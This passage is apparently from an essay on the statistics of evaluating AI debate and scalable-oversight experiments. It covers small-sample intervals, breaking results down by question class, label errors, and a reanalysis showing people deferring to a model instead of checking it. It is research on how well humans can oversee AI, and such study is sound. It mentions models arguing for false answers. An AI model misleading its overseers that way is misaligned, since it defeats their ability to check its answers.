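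Running more debates on each question helps only up to a point. Miller calculates that, in an example where question difficulty is spread evenly, *K* answers per question reduce the variance of a model's average score to (1 + 2/*K*)/3 of its value with one answer. Three answers bring it down to 56%, but no number of answers can bring it below 33% without adding more questions.

Questions about the same world are also related, but three worlds are too few to resample. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 groups for the usual corrections to work properly. Maiorino's Phase 2 intervals resample questions, and he describes the result as a finding about "our three fictional worlds". Such intervals can't support a much broader claim. A table of effects by world would show whether one world accounts for most of the result.

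### What six questions can show

If judges made no mistakes on the six fully resolvable questions, the usual 95% interval would have zero width. An exact interval asks which error rates *p* could plausibly have produced six correct verdicts. Its upper limit satisfies (1 − *p*)⁶ = 0.025, so

*p* = 1 − 0.025^(1/6) ≈ 46%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, consider the exact method too cautious. They recommend either Wilson's interval, which gives an upper limit of 39%, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all error rates as equally likely, which gives 41%. So even a perfect result can't rule out that judges err on more than a third of such questions. It would take 72 questions without a mistake to bring the exact method's upper limit below 5%.

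A bootstrap interval also has zero width when all six questions have the same result, because every resample is identical. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals for small samples missed the true value too often even in less extreme cases.

The effect of queries is a difference between two error rates. Phase 2's overall interval was about ±1.7 points, which gives some idea of how precisely an experiment of that size could measure the effect by class. If the classes had the same shares in Phase 2 as among the 106 questions, and effects varied equally within each class, the intervals for each class would be roughly as follows.

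| Questions | Share | Likely 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| all | 100% | ±1.7 points |
| none | 55.7% | ±2.3 points |
| partial | 38.7% | ±2.8 points |
| full | 5.7% | ±7.2 points |

At this precision, a test comparing "partial" with "none" would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points, which is larger than the overall effect of 3.9 points. Failing to find a difference would therefore be weak evidence that none exists. The final experiment had far more questions (1,070). If 5.7% of them were fully resolvable, that would be about 61 questions, and a perfect record on those would put the exact upper limit on the error rate near 6%.

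A small class can be merged with a larger one, but this can hide the small class's effect. "Full" and "partial" are similar in that the replies favour the correct answer in both. If they were merged, though, 41 of the 47 questions would be partial, so the merged effect would provide almost no information about the other six. Applying it to those six would mean assuming that a clean split affects judges in the same way as a weak hint, which seems doubtful.

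Partial pooling moves each class's estimate towards the overall effect, and moves imprecise estimates further. The new estimate is λ_*c* τ_*c* + (1 − λ_*c*) τ, with

λ_*c* = σ²/(σ² + SE_*c*²),

where SE_*c* is the standard error of the class effect and σ is the standard deviation of the true effects across classes. If σ were 3 points, λ would be about 0.4 for "full" and 0.87 for "none" at Phase 2's precision. An estimate of −8 points for "full" alongside an overall effect of +4 would become −0.8.

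The method assumes that the classes' effects vary around a common effect. The "full" class is the most likely to differ from the others, since one query can give the judge the answer, and pooling would hide much of that difference. Three classes also provide very little information about σ, so the researcher would largely be choosing its value.

With six questions, it is probably best to describe each one individually. A short table could list each question, the oracle's two replies and the number of wrong verdicts under each budget. This approach requires no assumptions about other questions, but it also can't support claims about them.

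A small class can also mislead readers looking for the worst case, because the class with the fewest questions has the noisiest estimate and will often look worst, or best, by chance. There is still good reason to look beyond the average. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) measure how much better a model does by arguing for the true answer than for the false one, averaged over questions. They suggest that later work should look at the worst scores, because one rare failure could be catastrophic.

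### When labels are wrong

Random labelling mistakes make classes look more alike than they are. Take true effects of 2 points in "partial" and 7 in "none", and let 20% of the questions under each label belong to the other class. The measured effects are then 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 3 and 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 2 = 6, so a gap of 5 points shrinks to 3. In general,

measured gap = (1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂) × true gap,

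where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the shares of wrong labels in the two classes. If a check of some labels provides estimates of these shares, the researcher can divide the measured gap by 0.6 to recover the true one. The interval grows by at least the same factor, so the correction removes the bias but does not restore the lost precision.

The formula holds only if mislabelled questions are typical of the class they really belong to, and ambiguous questions may not be. Vague wording may lead the oracle to reply "not addressed" to both answers, and may also make judges easier to mislead with a query. These questions would be labelled "none" and raise the effect measured for that class, so labelling mistakes could create a gap between classes as well as hide one.

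In the pilot, the oracle ran at temperature 0, which makes a model's replies to identical input nearly the same each time. Repeating a query would therefore reveal few unstable labels, but rewording it would reveal more. A researcher could then check whether the class effects change after excluding questions whose class changes under any rewording. The main result should still include all questions.

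### Applying the results to another mix of questions

Someone who plans to use debate on simpler questions might expect many more of them to be fully resolvable. They can replace the observed share of each class with the share they expect, *v_c*, and calculate Σ *v_c* τ_*c* from the published class effects, τ_*c*, alone.

Reweighting the results to a different mix of classes makes the estimate less precise. If half the questions were "full", 30% "partial" and 20% "none", the six "full" questions would determine half of the estimate, and the 106 questions would provide only as much information about the new mix as 22 drawn from it directly. At Phase 2's precision, the interval would grow from ±1.7 to about ±3.7 points, and that doesn't account for how poorly six questions represent their class.

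Reweighting the results with new class shares also corrects only for the mix of classes, not for differences within a class. A fully resolvable question about a contract may differ from one about a fictional blockade in how judges deliberate, what they ask and how often the oracle errs. Setting a class's share to zero gives the same number as filtering it out, but readers can see the choice and the data remain available.

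### Objections to reporting by class

Reporting more figures increases the chance of a false positive. The simplest protection is to name the overall effect as the main result, run one test for differences between classes, and present the class effects as estimates without declaring each one significant or not. A researcher who wants three separate tests can use Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 3 and the next by 2, so p-values of 0.02 and 0.03 would both become 0.06. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can apply this correction to every comparison it runs, including those by subset, so that users can't correct only for the results they choose to show.

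Writing down predictions in advance makes it harder to invent explanations after seeing the results, which statistical corrections don't prevent. Otherwise, someone could credit the shortcut if queries helped on fully resolvable questions, or say that the judge had stopped reading the arguments if they hurt. The existing explanations for the harm predict different patterns. If wrong replies mislead judges, the harm should be greatest where the oracle favoured the wrong answer, which is part of the "none" class. If the conversational format is to blame, as Maiorino suspects, the harm should be similar in all three classes. Researchers could still record such predictions for Phase 2 before anyone calculates its class effects.

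The lack of human validation limits what the labels mean, but the breakdown can still be reported. A heading such as "oracle affirmed neither answer" is a weaker claim than "unresolvable" and is accurate even if the oracle misread the page. People could also check the six full questions and a random sample of the others in an afternoon.

### How a breakdown changed the reading of an oversight result

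Bowman and colleagues (2022) reported that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than people alone or the model alone. They suggested that participants' strategies, such as cross-examining the model, contributed to the gain. In *Confirmation Bias*, an AAAI paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the transcripts and found a less encouraging explanation for part of it.

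On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, participants whose final answer was right sent the model 4.52 messages on average, and those whose final answer was wrong sent 5.60. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. The pattern didn't appear on QuALITY, where people had five minutes for a long story they couldn't already know. Recchia and colleagues infer that participants on MMLU may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

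People who answer the questions they know and defer to the model on the rest can outscore both the model and themselves working alone, without checking any of the model's answers. Suppose they know 40% of the answers and guess among four options otherwise, so they score 55% alone. If the model is right 60% of the time, whether or not they know the answer, together they score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 76%. With a model that is right 95% of the time, they score 97%, so the gain over the model falls from 16 points to 2. An oversight method that worked this way would add little by the time models became hard to check.

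The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Recchia and colleagues used the number of messages, which participants chose themselves, as a clue to whether participants knew the answers. Hard questions could produce both longer conversations and more mistakes even if the conversations helped. Asking participants for their answer before the conversation would more cleanly separate the questions they could already answer from those they couldn't.

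In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues did ask beforehand, and they also knew in advance which 12 of the model's 48 answers were wrong. All 106 participants saw the model's answer and researched it online, and about half also received research suggestions written by the model. Overall accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without, not a significant difference. In an exploratory breakdown, both groups moved equally far towards the model's wrong answers, but the group with suggestions moved less far towards its right ones (p = 0.028).

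By contrast, a preliminary experiment in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of the paper, found that showing people the model's arguments for both answers improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but brought no overall advantage. The model was right on 75% of the questions, so a gain of, say, 12 points on the other 25% would add only 3 points to overall accuracy. If the model were wrong on 5%, the same gain would add 0.6 points and would probably go unnoticed in a study that reported only the average.
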